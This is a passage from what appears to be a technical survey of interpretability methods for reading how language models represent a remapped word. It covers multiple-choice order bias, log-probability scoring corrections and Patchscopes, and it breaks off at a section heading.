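| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five solved examples | Step-by-step reasoning, no examples |
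|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

These figures are for English. GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points with step-by-step reasoning in Chinese, so a test of remapped words in another language needs its own check for bias. A version of DeepSeek-V3.2 that reasons at length before answering showed almost no bias.

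However, reasoning is an awkward remedy for a concept readout because it gives the model extra steps to work out the referent after the question. Changing the order of the candidates avoids this problem. *GYROval* describes reordering as the only workable remedy when a commercial service returns only text.

### When solved examples take over

The 56.9-point gap for Qwen3-1.7B appeared when the prompt included solved examples, which someone might add just to show the answer format. Liu (2026) studied an extreme version of this effect in *In-Context Fixation*. Each prompt contained eight short, labelled descriptions, followed by a new one such as "barks, fetches sticks". When all eight labels were "cat", six base models (without instruction tuning) of up to 8 billion parameters preferred "dog" to "cat" for at most 12% of the dog descriptions. When the prompt had equal numbers of both labels,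 they did so for 51% to 86%.

The labels don't have to agree with each other. When Liu replaced them with a mixture of "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb", the models gave 42% to 67% of the probability to those five strings and less than 0.2% to "dog". Liu concludes that the models treat the demonstrated labels as the complete set of possible answers. However, they don't always rule out other labels. In another test with four animals, leaving "dog" out of the demonstrated labels made it much less probable, but it still reached 35% and 41% in two of the three models.

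Liu then applied the logit lens to Llama-3.2-1B. In layers 9 to 11, "dog" ranked above "cat" for nearly all the dog descriptions, even when every label was "cat". By layer 14, it did so for none of them. Liu interprets this to mean that the model computes the right answer and later layers override it. If so, a forced choice can fail even though the concept can be decoded a few layers earlier.

The lens result is open to doubt because the score covers only dog descriptions, and a general preference for the word "dog" in those layers would produce the same score. With balanced labels the score also began near 100% and ended at 49%, about what guessing would give. Patching provides better evidence that the labels act at particular layers. In Pythia-1B, Liu replaced attention outputs at three layers with those from a run that had correct labels, which closed 98% of the gap in the probability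 of "dog". This shows that those layers carry the influence of the labels, but not that the answer was already complete in the middle of the network.

For the doctor question, it is safest to use no solved examples. If a small model needs them to learn the format, each letter should be the correct answer equally often. The final example needs particular care, because Liu found that a single correct example placed last could raise accuracy from 0% to 100%. These results may not fully apply to chat models. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the proper chat format reduced the gap between the two kinds of labels to 18 points.

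### The format changes the internal state

The format of a question also affects the vectors that drive the answer. Opiełka and colleagues studied seven relations between words, including opposites, synonyms and cause and effect, in two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models. They presented each relation through solved examples in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice.

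To find the attention heads that influence the answer, they scrambled the examples in a prompt so that the relation disappeared, inserted one head's average output from intact prompts, and measured how much more likely the right answer became. The summed output of the most influential heads is called a function vector. For the same relation, such as "opposite", the function vectors from open questions and from multiple choice were nearly orthogonal, meaning that their directions were almost unrelated.

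Opiełka and colleagues then selected a second set of heads, those whose outputs were similar for prompts that shared a relation, whatever the format. They call the sum of these heads' outputs a concept vector. The top 20 heads in each set had between zero and four heads in common, depending on the model.

Adding the vectors to a new prompt showed the difference. The prompt contained examples of opposites mixed with French translations, followed by "salty". Without an added vector, Llama-3.1-70B favoured the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of only 2%. A function vector for opposites taken from English open questions raised that probability by 56 percentage points. The one taken from multiple-choice questions mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket, by 53 points, because answers in those prompts began with a bracket. Concept vectors from the same two sources raised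 "sweet" by 49 and 35 points, but they were ineffective when the prompt did not already contain the relation.

An earlier paper, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), suggests why multiple choice differs from other formats. In Llama 3.1, the function vectors of multiple-choice prompts resembled each other even when one prompt was about opposites and another about categories. The attention heads that produced these vectors were especially sensitive to whether the answer was already in the prompt or the model had to generate it. This fits the distinction between recognition and recall, although multiple-choice and open-ended prompts also differ in whether the answer is a letter or a word.

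These experiments tested relations that models learned in training, and nobody has shown the same split for a word like the remapped "doctor". Still, they are a reason not to assume that a forced choice and a one-word question measure the same internal state. If a researcher finds the heads that drive the choice of "A", the vectors those heads produce may relate more to answering multiple-choice questions than to forests.

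### Does choosing reveal more than free answers?

In one large comparison, forced choice was a better guide to hidden states than free association. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight instruction-tuned models on 5,000 common nouns. In the forced-choice task, a model saw one noun and 16 candidates and had to pick the two most closely related. In free association, it saw only the noun and wrote five associated words. For each task, the researchers counted two nouns as similar if they led to similar responses, then checked whether those nouns also had similar hidden states.

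The average correlation with hidden-state similarity was 0.43 for forced choice and 0.18 for free association. But part of what forced choice recovers is common to many models. Similarities computed from the hidden states of the other seven models correlated at 0.74 with those of the model being tested. Schiekiera and colleagues used those seven models and two standard sets of word vectors to predict hidden-state similarity for new words, which explained about 57% of the variance. Adding forced choice raised this by 2.2 percentage points, and adding free association raised it by 0.2.

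The design of the tasks explains much of the difference. Forced choice paired each noun with every other noun once, across 313 lists, so it gave comparable information about distant and close relations. Free association mostly returned the same strong associates, with about 22 different words per noun over 126 attempts, and two nouns often had few answers in common.

A single list of four candidates for "doctor" doesn't provide this coverage. To get something similar, a researcher would have to combine the passage with many lists, changing the distractors and their order each time. The nouns in this study also had their ordinary meanings and appeared without a passage, so we don't yet know whether forced choice keeps its advantage when context has changed a word's meaning. Because the analysis is correlational, it shows that choices and hidden states group words in similar ways, but not that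 those hidden states produce the choices.

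## What does the log-probability of the target word measure?

With a forced choice, the model reads the candidate words before it answers. Measuring the target word's log-probability avoids this, because the researcher adds only an unfinished probe sentence, "In this passage, the word 'doctor' refers to a", and scores "forest" as the next word. Researchers can also use the score to detect changes that don't affect the greedy output, such as a rise in the probability of "forest" from 1% to 20% while "hospital" remains the most likely next word.

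Let $x$ be the passage together with the probe, and let the target's name $t$ consist of the tokens $t_1$ to $t_n$. The score is the sum of the token log-probabilities:

$$\log P(t\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i\mid x,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

The researcher feeds the name to the model one token at a time and records the probability of each token, whether or not the model would have chosen it. The wording of the probe can greatly affect these probabilities. For example, ending it with "a" makes "orchard" and "woods" ungrammatical, so low probabilities for those words would be weak evidence about the passage.

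### Three corrections

A score of −2.5 for "forest" is hard to interpret by itself because it depends on the concept mapping and also on how common the word is, how well it fits the probe, and how strongly the moss and the deer suggest it. Researchers therefore compare it with a second score.

One option is to subtract the score of the same word in a context $x_0$ that lacks the mapping:

$$\log P(t\mid x)-\log P(t\mid x_0)$$

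Choosing as $x_0$ the control passage, in which an ordinary doctor lives among moss and deer, removes much of the effect of the topic. Other control contexts remove other influences.

Another option is to stay with one context and subtract the score of the distractor $d$:

$$\log P(t\mid x)-\log P(d\mid x)$$

This difference is also called the log odds. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) uses it for stories in which an object moves, subtracting the log-probability of the final location (such as "basket") from that of the original one ("box"). The difference cancels anything that makes both words more or less probable after the probe, but it does not correct for one word being more common than the other.

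The remaining correction divides the word's probability by its probability under a neutral prompt. The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

$$\text{PMI}=\log\frac{P(t\mid x)}{P(t\mid x_{\text{neutral}})}$$

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, proposed using a short piece of the original prompt, usually its ending, as the neutral prompt. For the doctor passage, this could be "The word refers to a". They chose this over an empty prompt because a word's probability without any context varied greatly in the models they tested. PMI is the same subtraction as the comparison with $x_0$, but the second context is almost empty, so it corrects for how common "forest" is but not for the effect of the topic.

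### A raw score and a corrected score that disagree

The next table shows how these scores can point to different concepts. All its numbers are invented.

| | "forest" | "hospital" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability after the usage version | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Probability after the control passage | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Probability after the neutral prompt | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Raw log-probability, usage version | −2.53 | −2.12 |
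| Change from the control passage | +1.39 | −0.51 |
| PMI | +4.38 | +3.00 |

"Hospital" ranks higher than "forest" on the raw score. Subtracting the distractor's score doesn't change the ranking, since it gives the gap between the two raw scores, −0.41. But "forest" ranks higher in the comparison with the control passage and on PMI.

Both results are correct. After the usage version, the model is still more likely to write "hospital", but the mapping has made "forest" four times as probable as in the control and reduced the probability of "hospital" by 40%. The raw score shows which word the model would produce, while the comparison with the control shows whether the passage moved the model towards the new meaning. A researcher can also subtract the distractor's score from the target's in each context and compare the differences. These differences, the log odds, are −0.41 after the usage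 version and −2.30 after the control, so the mapping raised them by 1.90.

PMI is also positive for "hospital", because a passage full of the word "doctor" makes "hospital" more probable than a bare probe does. A positive PMI for "forest" could likewise come from mentions of moss and deer alone. Corrected scores can also make a negligible change look important. If the probability of "forest" rose from one in a million to one in ten thousand, its score would rise by 4.6 units, but the model would still almost never write it, so it is best to report the raw probabilities alongside any corrected score.

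### Long names and leading spaces

Names with several tokens are hard to compare with shorter ones because each extra token can only lower the summed log-probability. Suppose "hospital" is one token with a log-probability of −2.1, while "woodland" consists of "wood" at −4.0 and "land" at −0.2 (these numbers are also invented). The sum for "woodland" is −4.2, so it is about one-eighth as probable as "hospital". Dividing each sum by the number of tokens gives −2.1 for both words.

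The sum of the tokens' log-probabilities is the better measure of how likely the model is to write the name. With the average, a predictable second token can make up for an improbable first one, as when "land" follows "wood". Averaging still often improves accuracy on multiple-choice tests. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that it may partly correct for word frequency, because tokenisers tend to produce vocabularies whose tokens are about equally common, which makes a word's token count a rough measure of its rarity.

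It is sensible to report both the sum and the average, because if they favour different words, the conclusion depends on the scoring rule. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) reports both because the correct and incorrect forms it compares can differ in length. The forms Ukrainian uses to address someone are on average 0.46 tokens longer than the basic forms.

Scoring only the first token of a long name can be misleading, because other words may start with the same token. The probability of "wood" includes the probability of "woodland", "woodpecker" and every other continuation that starts with "wood". A researcher who wants the probability of the complete word "wood" must also check that the word ends there.

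The score also depends on spaces, which are easy to overlook. Many tokenisers attach the space before a word to the word itself, so "forest" with a leading space and "forest" without one are different tokens with separate probabilities. After a probe that ends in "refers to a", the version with the space is the more likely one. If the researcher scores the other version, or leaves a stray space at the end of the probe, the score can fall sharply even though the model represents the passage in the same way. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) avoids this by using leading spaces and the same formatting throughout.

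### Surface form competition

A model divides its probability among all the ways of expressing a concept. If it gives some to "woodland", less is left for "forest", even though either answer would show that it understood the passage. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition. In their main example, a person wants to submerge himself in water, and the options include "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". The model would be more likely to write "bathtub", which isn't an option. "Whirlpool bath" is a rare phrase, so it can score lower than "puddle" even if the model gives most of its probability to baths of some kind.

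They also measured how much wording affects the log-probability when the meaning barely changes. As a continuation of "The bar closed because", GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, which makes the first more than 50 times as probable. They then put each reason first and scored the statement that the bar closed, so the scored words were the same for both reasons. The log-probability was then about −12 in both cases.

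PMI is meant to do something similar without reversing the text. With the largest GPT-3 model, it raised accuracy on a set of elementary science questions from 33.2% to 58.0%. But on HellaSwag, which tests choosing a plausible continuation, it lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%, while averaging over tokens reached 77.2%. These models are old, but the results show that no single correction suits every task.

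There is a simple check for whether competition could have changed the winner. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, consider the worst case, in which all the probability outside the candidates belongs to synonyms of the runner-up. With two candidates whose probabilities are $p_1>p_2$, the winner is safe if

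$$1-(p_1+p_2)<p_1-p_2$$

In their example, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. The remaining 0.10 is smaller than the gap of 0.20, so adding all of it to "puddle" would not change the order. In the doctor example, the gap between "hospital" and "forest" is only 0.04 and 0.80 of the probability lies elsewhere, so adding the probability of synonyms could easily reverse the order.

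Putting the candidates in the prompt reduces the competition but turns the readout into a forced choice. It can also cause contextual entrainment. When Wiegreffe and colleagues showed models the answer options of an exam without the question, the options' combined probability rose from about 0% to 67% on average.

The study also found that PMI is biased against concepts that answer many questions, because it divides by the concept's probability under the neutral prompt, which is already high for such concepts. PMI always improved accuracy when the prompt left out the options, as a probe sentence does, but it generally lowered accuracy in the strongest models, which did best when they saw the options.

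### Adding up the synonyms

A more direct remedy is to add the probabilities of several names for the same concept. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces*, use a weighted version. Their data come from CoInCo, a collection of substitutes that people proposed for words in real sentences. For "article" in a sentence about a reporter, the substitutes might be "story" from three people, "piece" from two, and "report" and "item" from one each. If $Y$ is the set of substitutes and the weight $w_y$ is proportional to the number of people who proposed $y$, the score is

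$$m=\log\sum_{y\in Y}w_y\,p(y\mid x)$$

Cruz and Aji tested whether strengthening one sense of a word inside a small model would shift its predictions towards the human substitutes. They added a component to the model that splits each word into several sense vectors, strengthened one vector at a time and measured the change in $m$ over 5,161 cases. When they chose the vector using the model's own top predictions, $m$ rose in 89.8% of cases, compared with about half for a random vector. The average gain was only 0.0011, or about 0.1% more weighted probability, so the score can detect shifts far too small to change an answer. They kept only single-token substitutes, which avoids the length problem but would exclude a name such as "woodland" in many tokenisers.

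To use this score for the doctor passage, a researcher could ask ten people what "doctor" refers to. Suppose six say "forest", three "woodland" and one "wood", and the model gives these complete words probabilities of 0.08, 0.05 and 0.03. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the weighted sum is 0.066. If the control passage gives 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, the sum there is 0.016, so $m$ rises by 1.42. (All these numbers are invented.)

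The weights shrink every term, so the weighted sum is smaller than the probability that the model names the concept. This doesn't matter when comparing the same list across contexts, because a constant factor cancels. For comparing two concepts, adding the probabilities without weights is clearer. The three forest words total 0.16. If "clinic" has a probability of 0.02, the hospital words total 0.14, so the forest words have the higher total even though "hospital" is still the most probable single word.

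These totals depend on the lists, and a longer list can only raise a concept's total, so the lists should be fixed in advance and cover both concepts equally well. Near-synonyms also differ in meaning, as *Apples to Apples?* (2026) points out in arguing that there is no reason to expect a model to give paraphrases equal probability. For example, a wood is usually smaller than a forest, and a detail in the passage may lead a model to prefer one word. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) tracks the probability outside all the listed meanings, which it calls unexpressed mass. In the doctor example, the unexpressed mass would be 0.70, so the comparison would cover less than a third of the model's probability.

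*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) instead scores each answer by its most probable paraphrase, on the grounds that one likely wording is enough to show that the model knows a fact, whereas a sum or average would test whether the model gives every wording a high probability. This is a good objection to adding log-probabilities, because one improbable synonym greatly lowers the total, but not to adding probabilities, because an improbable synonym contributes almost nothing. The choice of score changes the result in the doctor example, where "hospital" is the most probable single word but the forest has the higher total.

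### Are probabilities better than asking?

For a time, the main reason to prefer probabilities was that models were poor at answering questions about language. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared direct probability measurements with prompted answers in six models. In one test, they measured whether "arrow" or "interview" was more probable after "The archer released the". They also gave the models the same sentence and asked which word was more likely to come next. The direct measurement nearly always did at least as well as the questions, and the two agreed less as the questions moved further from plain next-word prediction. They concluded that a wrong answer to such a question doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge.

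That conclusion still holds, but probabilities no longer have a general advantage over prompting. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) tested 17 instruction-tuned models with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters on sentences in which the right emphasis depends on the context. For example, after "Who did Phil give a book to?", "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is better than "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator". Comparing the probabilities of the two sentences beat chance in every model and worked better than prompting in the smaller ones. In several larger models, however, asking which sentence was better was more accurate, reaching 95.3% in the best case.

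Pasternak's explanation is that a model rarely writes emphasised words unprompted, which makes the probabilities of both sentences less informative. To test this, Pasternak marked emphasis by putting random strings of symbols around the word instead of using capitals and bold type. Accuracy fell more for sentence probabilities than for forced choice, and the number of cases in which forced choice was significantly better rose from five to twelve.

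The same problem could affect remapped words. Models seldom write that a doctor is a forest, so the probe may give "forest" a low probability even if the model would pick it from a list. So a low log-probability for the target word is also weak evidence that the mapping is missing.

*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports another exception. It tested inferences such as the one from "some" to "not all", and direct probabilities gave lower accuracy than prompting in nearly all models. But the study counted every "true" response as correct, so a model that tends to output "true" would also score well when prompted.

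The distinction is less clear for the doctor passage than in these studies, because the probe sentence is also a request for the referent. Comparing the log-probabilities of "trees" and "patients" after "The children got lost among the doctor's" would be closer to what Hu and Levy meant by direct measurement.

### How strongly does the old meaning persist?

Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, uses target log-probabilities to measure how much a word's ordinary meaning interferes with a new definition. The design borrows from the Stroop task in psychology, where people name a printed word's ink colour and are slower if the word names a different colour. In the study's doctor example, one prompt states that a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest" and continues, "Using only this glossary, a word related to 'doctor' is". The target is "forest" and the distractor is "hospital".

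The control prompt defines a fairly neutral word, such as "class", as "forest" and then asks about "class". Target and distractor stay the same, so their frequency and length cannot explain a difference between the two prompts. Copying "forest" from the definition is possible in both. For each prompt, Wang subtracts the distractor's log-probability from the target's to get a margin, $S$. The interference is the average margin over six neutral words minus the margin in the conflict prompt:

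$$\Delta=\overline{S}_{\text{neutral}}-S_{\text{conflict}}$$

In Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, the average neutral margin for the doctor item is 16.64 and the conflict margin is 8.03, so $\Delta$ is 8.61. The ordinary meaning of "doctor" cuts the odds of "forest" over "hospital" by a factor of more than 5,000, but "forest" remains about 3,000 times as probable as "hospital". If we checked only which word was more probable, we would count this as a success and miss the interference.

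Wang tested 176 items, each in four wordings: a game rule, a glossary, a technical document and a definition limited to one passage. The 11 models had 1 to 9 billion parameters. Average interference was positive in all of them, from 1.31 to 2.71, so the old meaning reduced the odds by a factor of roughly 4 to 15. Average interference was also positive for every wording, strongest for the game rule (3.15) and weakest for the technical document (1.75).

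The table shows the results for the four kinds of remapping. The last column shows how much interference increases with each unit of the model's ordinary preference for the distractor. Wang measured this preference with prompts such as "a word related to doctor is", which contain no definition.

| Kind of remapping | Items | Example (distractor) | Average interference | Extra interference per unit of preference |
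|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite meaning | 80 | "small" means "big" ("tiny") | 1.16 | 0.026, not significant |
| Arbitrary meaning | 36 | "apple" means "river" ("fruit") | 3.97 | 0.202 |
| Another sense or entity | 30 | "jaguar" means "car" ("animal") | 2.66 | 0.150 |
| Technical meaning | 30 | "thread" means "process" ("sewing") | 2.54 | 0.185 |

Across all the items, each extra unit of preference for the distractor went with 0.114 more units of interference (95% interval 0.08 to 0.15). The regression used 7,744 observations and controlled for the frequency and token counts of target and distractor, the wording, the kind of remapping, and the model's family, size and instruction tuning. It also controlled for whether the target already scored higher than the distractor when no definition was given. A more conservative analysis, which allowed for differences between individual items and models,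 gave a much wider interval, from 0.01 to 0.21. The relationship is modest. A preference ten units stronger, or odds about 22,000 times as high, predicts about 1.1 more units of interference.

Interference was lower in larger and instruction-tuned models, so it may be lower in current commercial systems than in these results. The opposite-meaning items are also hard to compare with the rest because their prompts asked for "a synonym of" the word. When prompts ask for "a word related to" it, a model that fully treats "doctor" as meaning "forest" might reasonably answer "tree" instead of "forest". The neutral prompts have the same flaw, so it should affect the comparison with them less than it affects the raw scores.

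A smaller margin can mean that the target became less probable, that the distractor became more probable, or both. The main experiment doesn't show which happened. Wang measured the two words' logits separately in a patching experiment on opposite-meaning items in five small models. Wang replaced hidden states in the conflict prompt with those from the neutral prompt at three places: the defined word, the target in the definition, and the word in the question. This restored between 92% and 106% of the lost margin. The distractor's logit fell by 3.1 to 11.1 units. The target's logit changed by less than 2 units in four of the models and fell by 7 in the fifth.

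Wang then took the state at the target from a different item and left the other two replacements unchanged. The distractor's logit fell again, by 5.3 to 13.7 units, but the target's logit fell by 7.7 to 16.9, and the margin was worse than before patching in all five models. Suppressing the old association was therefore not enough without preserving support for the new meaning. The replacement state usually came from an item with a different target word, so the failure may partly reflect the wrong word rather than a broken link between the right word and its definition.

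These separate figures are changes in logits. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so part of the fall in both words' logits could be a shared shift of this kind. To find out whether "forest" becomes less probable when it competes with the old meaning of "doctor", a researcher would need its log-probability in both prompts as well as its margin over "hospital".

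## How does Patchscopes turn a hidden state into words?

When a researcher scores "forest" after a probe sentence, the model can use the whole passage while it processes the probe. In Patchscopes, the inspection prompt doesn't contain the passage, so any information about the passage in the model's continuation must have come through the one hidden state that the researcher inserted.

### Moving a state into another prompt

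Ghandeharioun and colleagues break the procedure into four steps:

1. Run a model $M$ on the source prompt $S$, here the doctor passage, and record $h_i^{\ell}$, the hidden state at token position $i$ and layer $\ell$.
2. Apply a transformation $f$ if the state needs one. When the same model makes both runs, researchers usually leave the state as it is.
3. Run a model $M^*$ on the inspection prompt $T$ up to layer $\ell^*$, and overwrite the state at position $i^*$ with the recorded one.
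4. Let the model compute the layers above $\ell^*$ and continue the text.

In symbols, with a bar over the state that belongs to the inspection run, the replacement is

$$\bar h_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^{\ell})$$

A reading therefore depends on nine choices. Four determine where the state comes from ($S$, $i$, $M$ and $\ell$), and the other five determine where it goes and in what form ($T$, $i^*$, $f$, $M^*$ and $\ell^*$).

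One simple inspection prompt is "cat->cat; 135->135; hello->hello; ?". Researchers call it an identity prompt because the same item appears on both sides of each arrow. The researcher replaces the hidden state at "?" with the one recorded at "doctor". If the model continues the pattern, it writes an arrow and then a word for what the inserted state represents, perhaps "forest", "hospital" or simply "doctor".

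An output of "doctor" would not be evidence against the concept mapping, because the prompt's pattern is to repeat the word. A hidden state can encode both a word and what the word refers to, and this prompt makes the model more likely to output the word.

### Layers, positions and prompts

The source layer matters because the hidden state changes from layer to layer. In the early layers, it holds little more than the word itself, so the continuation will probably be "doctor". By the middle layers, attention may have added information about the moss and the deer, and "forest" is most likely to appear there, if it appears at all. In the last layers, the state shifts towards predicting the next word of the passage, which is "turns" in "the whole doctor turns yellow".

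The position matters just as much. The usage version contains "doctor" twice. Only "The" precedes the first one, so its state is the same as in any other text that begins "The doctor" and cannot reflect the forest at any layer. The second comes after the clues about moss and deer but before the one about loggers. A researcher could add a neutral sentence at the end, such as "Everyone in the village knows the doctor", and take the state at its last word, which follows all the clues.

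The insertion layer determines how many layers are left to process the inserted state. It also determines how much the placeholder "?" can still influence later tokens, because "?" keeps its own states below that layer and later tokens can attend to them. In their interactive guide to the method, *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?*, Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024) suggest starting with the same layer for source and insertion. They add that inserting earlier can help with open-ended descriptions and that late insertion layers are generally less useful. Placing the insertion near the end of the prompt leaves fewer tokens that can attend to the placeholder's states.

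The inspection prompt determines what kind of answer comes out. A list of names with short descriptions, ending in a bare "x", leads the model to describe the inserted state. "The largest city in x" leads it to a single attribute. For the doctor passage, "x is a kind of" might separate "place" from "profession". (The wording can also push the model towards an answer regardless of the state, so these readings need controls.)

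### Top word, probability or description

The quickest result to record is the top word, the most probable one after the arrow. It requires no list of candidates, but it leaves out every less probable word.

Recording the probability of "forest" instead can reveal weaker effects. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the state from the usage version gives probabilities of 0.60 for "doctor", 0.09 for "forest" and 0.03 for "hospital", while the state from the control passage gives 0.62, 0.01 and 0.06. The top word is "doctor" both times, but the log odds of "forest" over "hospital" rise from −1.79 with the control passage to 1.10 with the usage version. The passage therefore affected the state without changing the top word.

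A generated description gives the most detail, but someone has to judge it, which raises the same problems with synonyms and lenient grading as one-word answers. For example, the model might write "large area covered with trees" without using the word "forest". A long description can also drift from the inserted state, because each new word depends partly on the words the model has already generated.

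### Recovering the next word

Ghandeharioun and colleagues first tested Patchscopes on a task with a clear right answer, which was to use a hidden state from one of a model's earlier layers to recover the word the model is about to write. They took 2,000 samples of random length from the Pile, a large text collection, and ran them through four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters. They then inserted the last token's hidden state into an identity prompt at the same layer and took the most probable next token, $\tilde t$.

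They compared this token with $p^L$, the model's own distribution at the end of the ordinary run. Precision at 1 is the share of samples in which $\tilde t$ is also the top word of $p^L$. Surprisal gives partial credit:

$$\text{surprisal}=-\log p^L(\tilde t)$$

For example, suppose the model itself gives "turns" a probability of 0.5 and "is" 0.3 (invented numbers). Decoding "is" counts as a miss for precision, but its surprisal is 1.20, not much worse than 0.69 for "turns".

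The identity prompt did better than the logit lens and the tuned lens (another vocabulary projection) in all four models from layer 10 upwards. Its advantage reached 98% in layers 18 to 22. All three methods did poorly in the first ten layers. Changing the repeated words made little difference, especially in the upper layers, but removing the examples and keeping only padding generally made the results worse.

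Part of this advantage comes from extra computation. After an insertion at layer 15, the model still runs all the later layers, whereas a lens skips them. The result shows that those layers can usually recover the prediction without the original text, but it doesn't show that the prediction was already complete at layer 15.

The test also differs from identifying a referent. A perfect score at the second "doctor" would mean recovering "turns", but would not show whether the same state can yield "forest".

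### Recovering an attribute

In a second experiment, Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested facts about named things, such as the largest city of the United States. They placed each name in five Wikipedia passages and took the hidden state at the name's last token ("States") from GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They then inserted that state at the "x" in "The largest city in x". They kept only facts that the model could produce from an ordinary prompt, which left 1,453 data points across 12 tasks. For comparison, they trained a probe for each task and layer to predict the answer from the same states.

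The table gives the accuracy for five of the tasks, averaged over source layers.

| Task | Probe | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive of a company | 5.0% | 47.8% |
| Currency of a country | 17.7% | 51.0% |
| Phase of a substance, such as liquid | 73.8% | 91.9% |
| Position a player has in a sport | 75.9% | 72.2% |
| Category of an object | 65.6% | 54.8% |

Patchscopes was significantly more accurate in six of the 12 tasks and significantly less accurate in one, the category of an object. It used no training data.

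However, the comparison favours Patchscopes in two ways. First, a Patchscopes reading counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in the first 20 generated tokens for at least one insertion layer, while the probe had one attempt per state. To use invented numbers again, if a wrong state independently had a 5% chance of producing the answer at each of 20 layers, it would succeed 64% of the time. Second, the probe could choose only among answers in its training data, and six of the tasks had fewer than 40 data points. This is a serious handicap when answers seldom repeat, as in naming chief executives.

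Even if the answer is correct, the state at "States" may have contained only the country's identity, and the layers above the insertion may have supplied "New York City". Similarly, if "An animal that lives in x is" produced "owl" for the doctor passage, which mentions no owls, this would suggest that the state identified something like a forest, without showing that it held anything about owls.

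### Watching a name take shape

The experiment in the original Patchscopes paper that is closest to the doctor question examined how the model's representation of a name changes from layer to layer. The inspection prompt listed Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung with a short description of each, followed by "x". For each of the first ten layers of Vicuna 13B, an open-weight chat model, Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the hidden state at the last token of a name and inserted it at the "x" in the same layer. For "Diana, Princess of Wales", the last token is "Wales". The descriptions changed as follows.

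| Layer | Description generated from the state at "Wales" |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | A country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | A country in Europe |
| 4 | A title held by female sovereigns or queens consort |
| 5 | The title of the Prince of Wales's wife |
| 6 | Diana, first wife of Prince Charles |

In the lowest layers, the model described only the last word of the name. In higher layers, it seems to have worked backwards through the name, adding "Princess of" and then "Diana". A lens, which only ranks single words, would show this progression less clearly.

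The Patchscopes paper tested the method on a larger scale with the 200 most popular and 200 least popular names in a question-answering data set, measuring how much the generated descriptions overlapped with those on Wikipedia. The overlap rose over the first five layers and then slowly fell. It was much lower for the least popular names.

The fall after layer 5 may come from the placeholder, "x". For "Paris Hilton", the descriptions went from a kind of pasta to the hotel chain and then to the person. From layer 7 on, the model described "x" instead, for example as a placeholder for a variable. When a state is inserted at a later layer, the following words can attend to more layers of the original "x". Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this placeholder contamination. Hussein and colleagues inserted every state into the first layer, which leaves almost nothing of the placeholder, and concluded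 that models usually resolve names in the first half of the network.

A similar series for "doctor" might go from a medical profession to a place and then to a forest. But Vicuna had learned who Diana was in training, and its source prompt contained only her name. None of the original experiments tested a remapped word, which has to get its meaning from the passage despite a strong association from training.

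### Decoding with a stronger model

A model may represent something it is too weak to describe, so the framework allows $M^*$ to be a different model from $M$. Since two models don't arrange their hidden states in the same way, the researcher has to learn a transformation $f$ between them, using pairs of states that the two models produced for the same text.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried this with smaller and larger versions of the same model. On the next-word test, precision with the best combinations of layers reached about 0.7 for Vicuna and 0.8 for Pythia. Inserting states from Vicuna 7B into Vicuna 13B also generally improved the descriptions of both popular and rare names. It helped less with Pythia, whose smaller version already gave better descriptions than the larger one.

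When a stronger model is used to read out a concept, it may put a vague representation into clear words, but it may also infer the forest from traces that the smaller model never combined. A learned transformation adds to this risk because it could also do some of the inference.

### Why a lens counts as a Patchscope

Suppose a researcher inserts the state at the very last layer. No attention is left to compute, so the rest of the inspection prompt can't affect the reading, and every prompt gives the same result. The model only normalises the state and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. Leaving out the normalisation, the result is

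$$p_i^{\ell}=\text{softmax}\left(W_U\,f(h_i^{\ell})\right)$$

This is a vocabulary projection, which is what a lens does. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore treat lenses as special cases of their framework that insert the hidden state at the last layer and differ in their choice of $f$.

The logit lens leaves the state unchanged, so $f(h)=h$. The tuned lens first corrects it with a matrix and a constant vector that researchers fit separately for each layer:

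$$f(h^{\ell})=A^{\ell}h^{\ell}+b^{\ell}$$

Ghandeharioun and colleagues chose $A^{\ell}$ and $b^{\ell}$ to bring the corrected state as close as possible to the actual final-layer state $h^L$ on 10,000 training texts $s$, by minimising

$$\sum_s \left\lVert A^{\ell}h_s^{\ell}+b^{\ell}-h_s^{L}\right\rVert^2$$

The original tuned lens has the same form, but it is trained to match the model's output probabilities instead of its final hidden state. Both training methods reward a lens for predicting the model's next word.

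### The Jacobian lens

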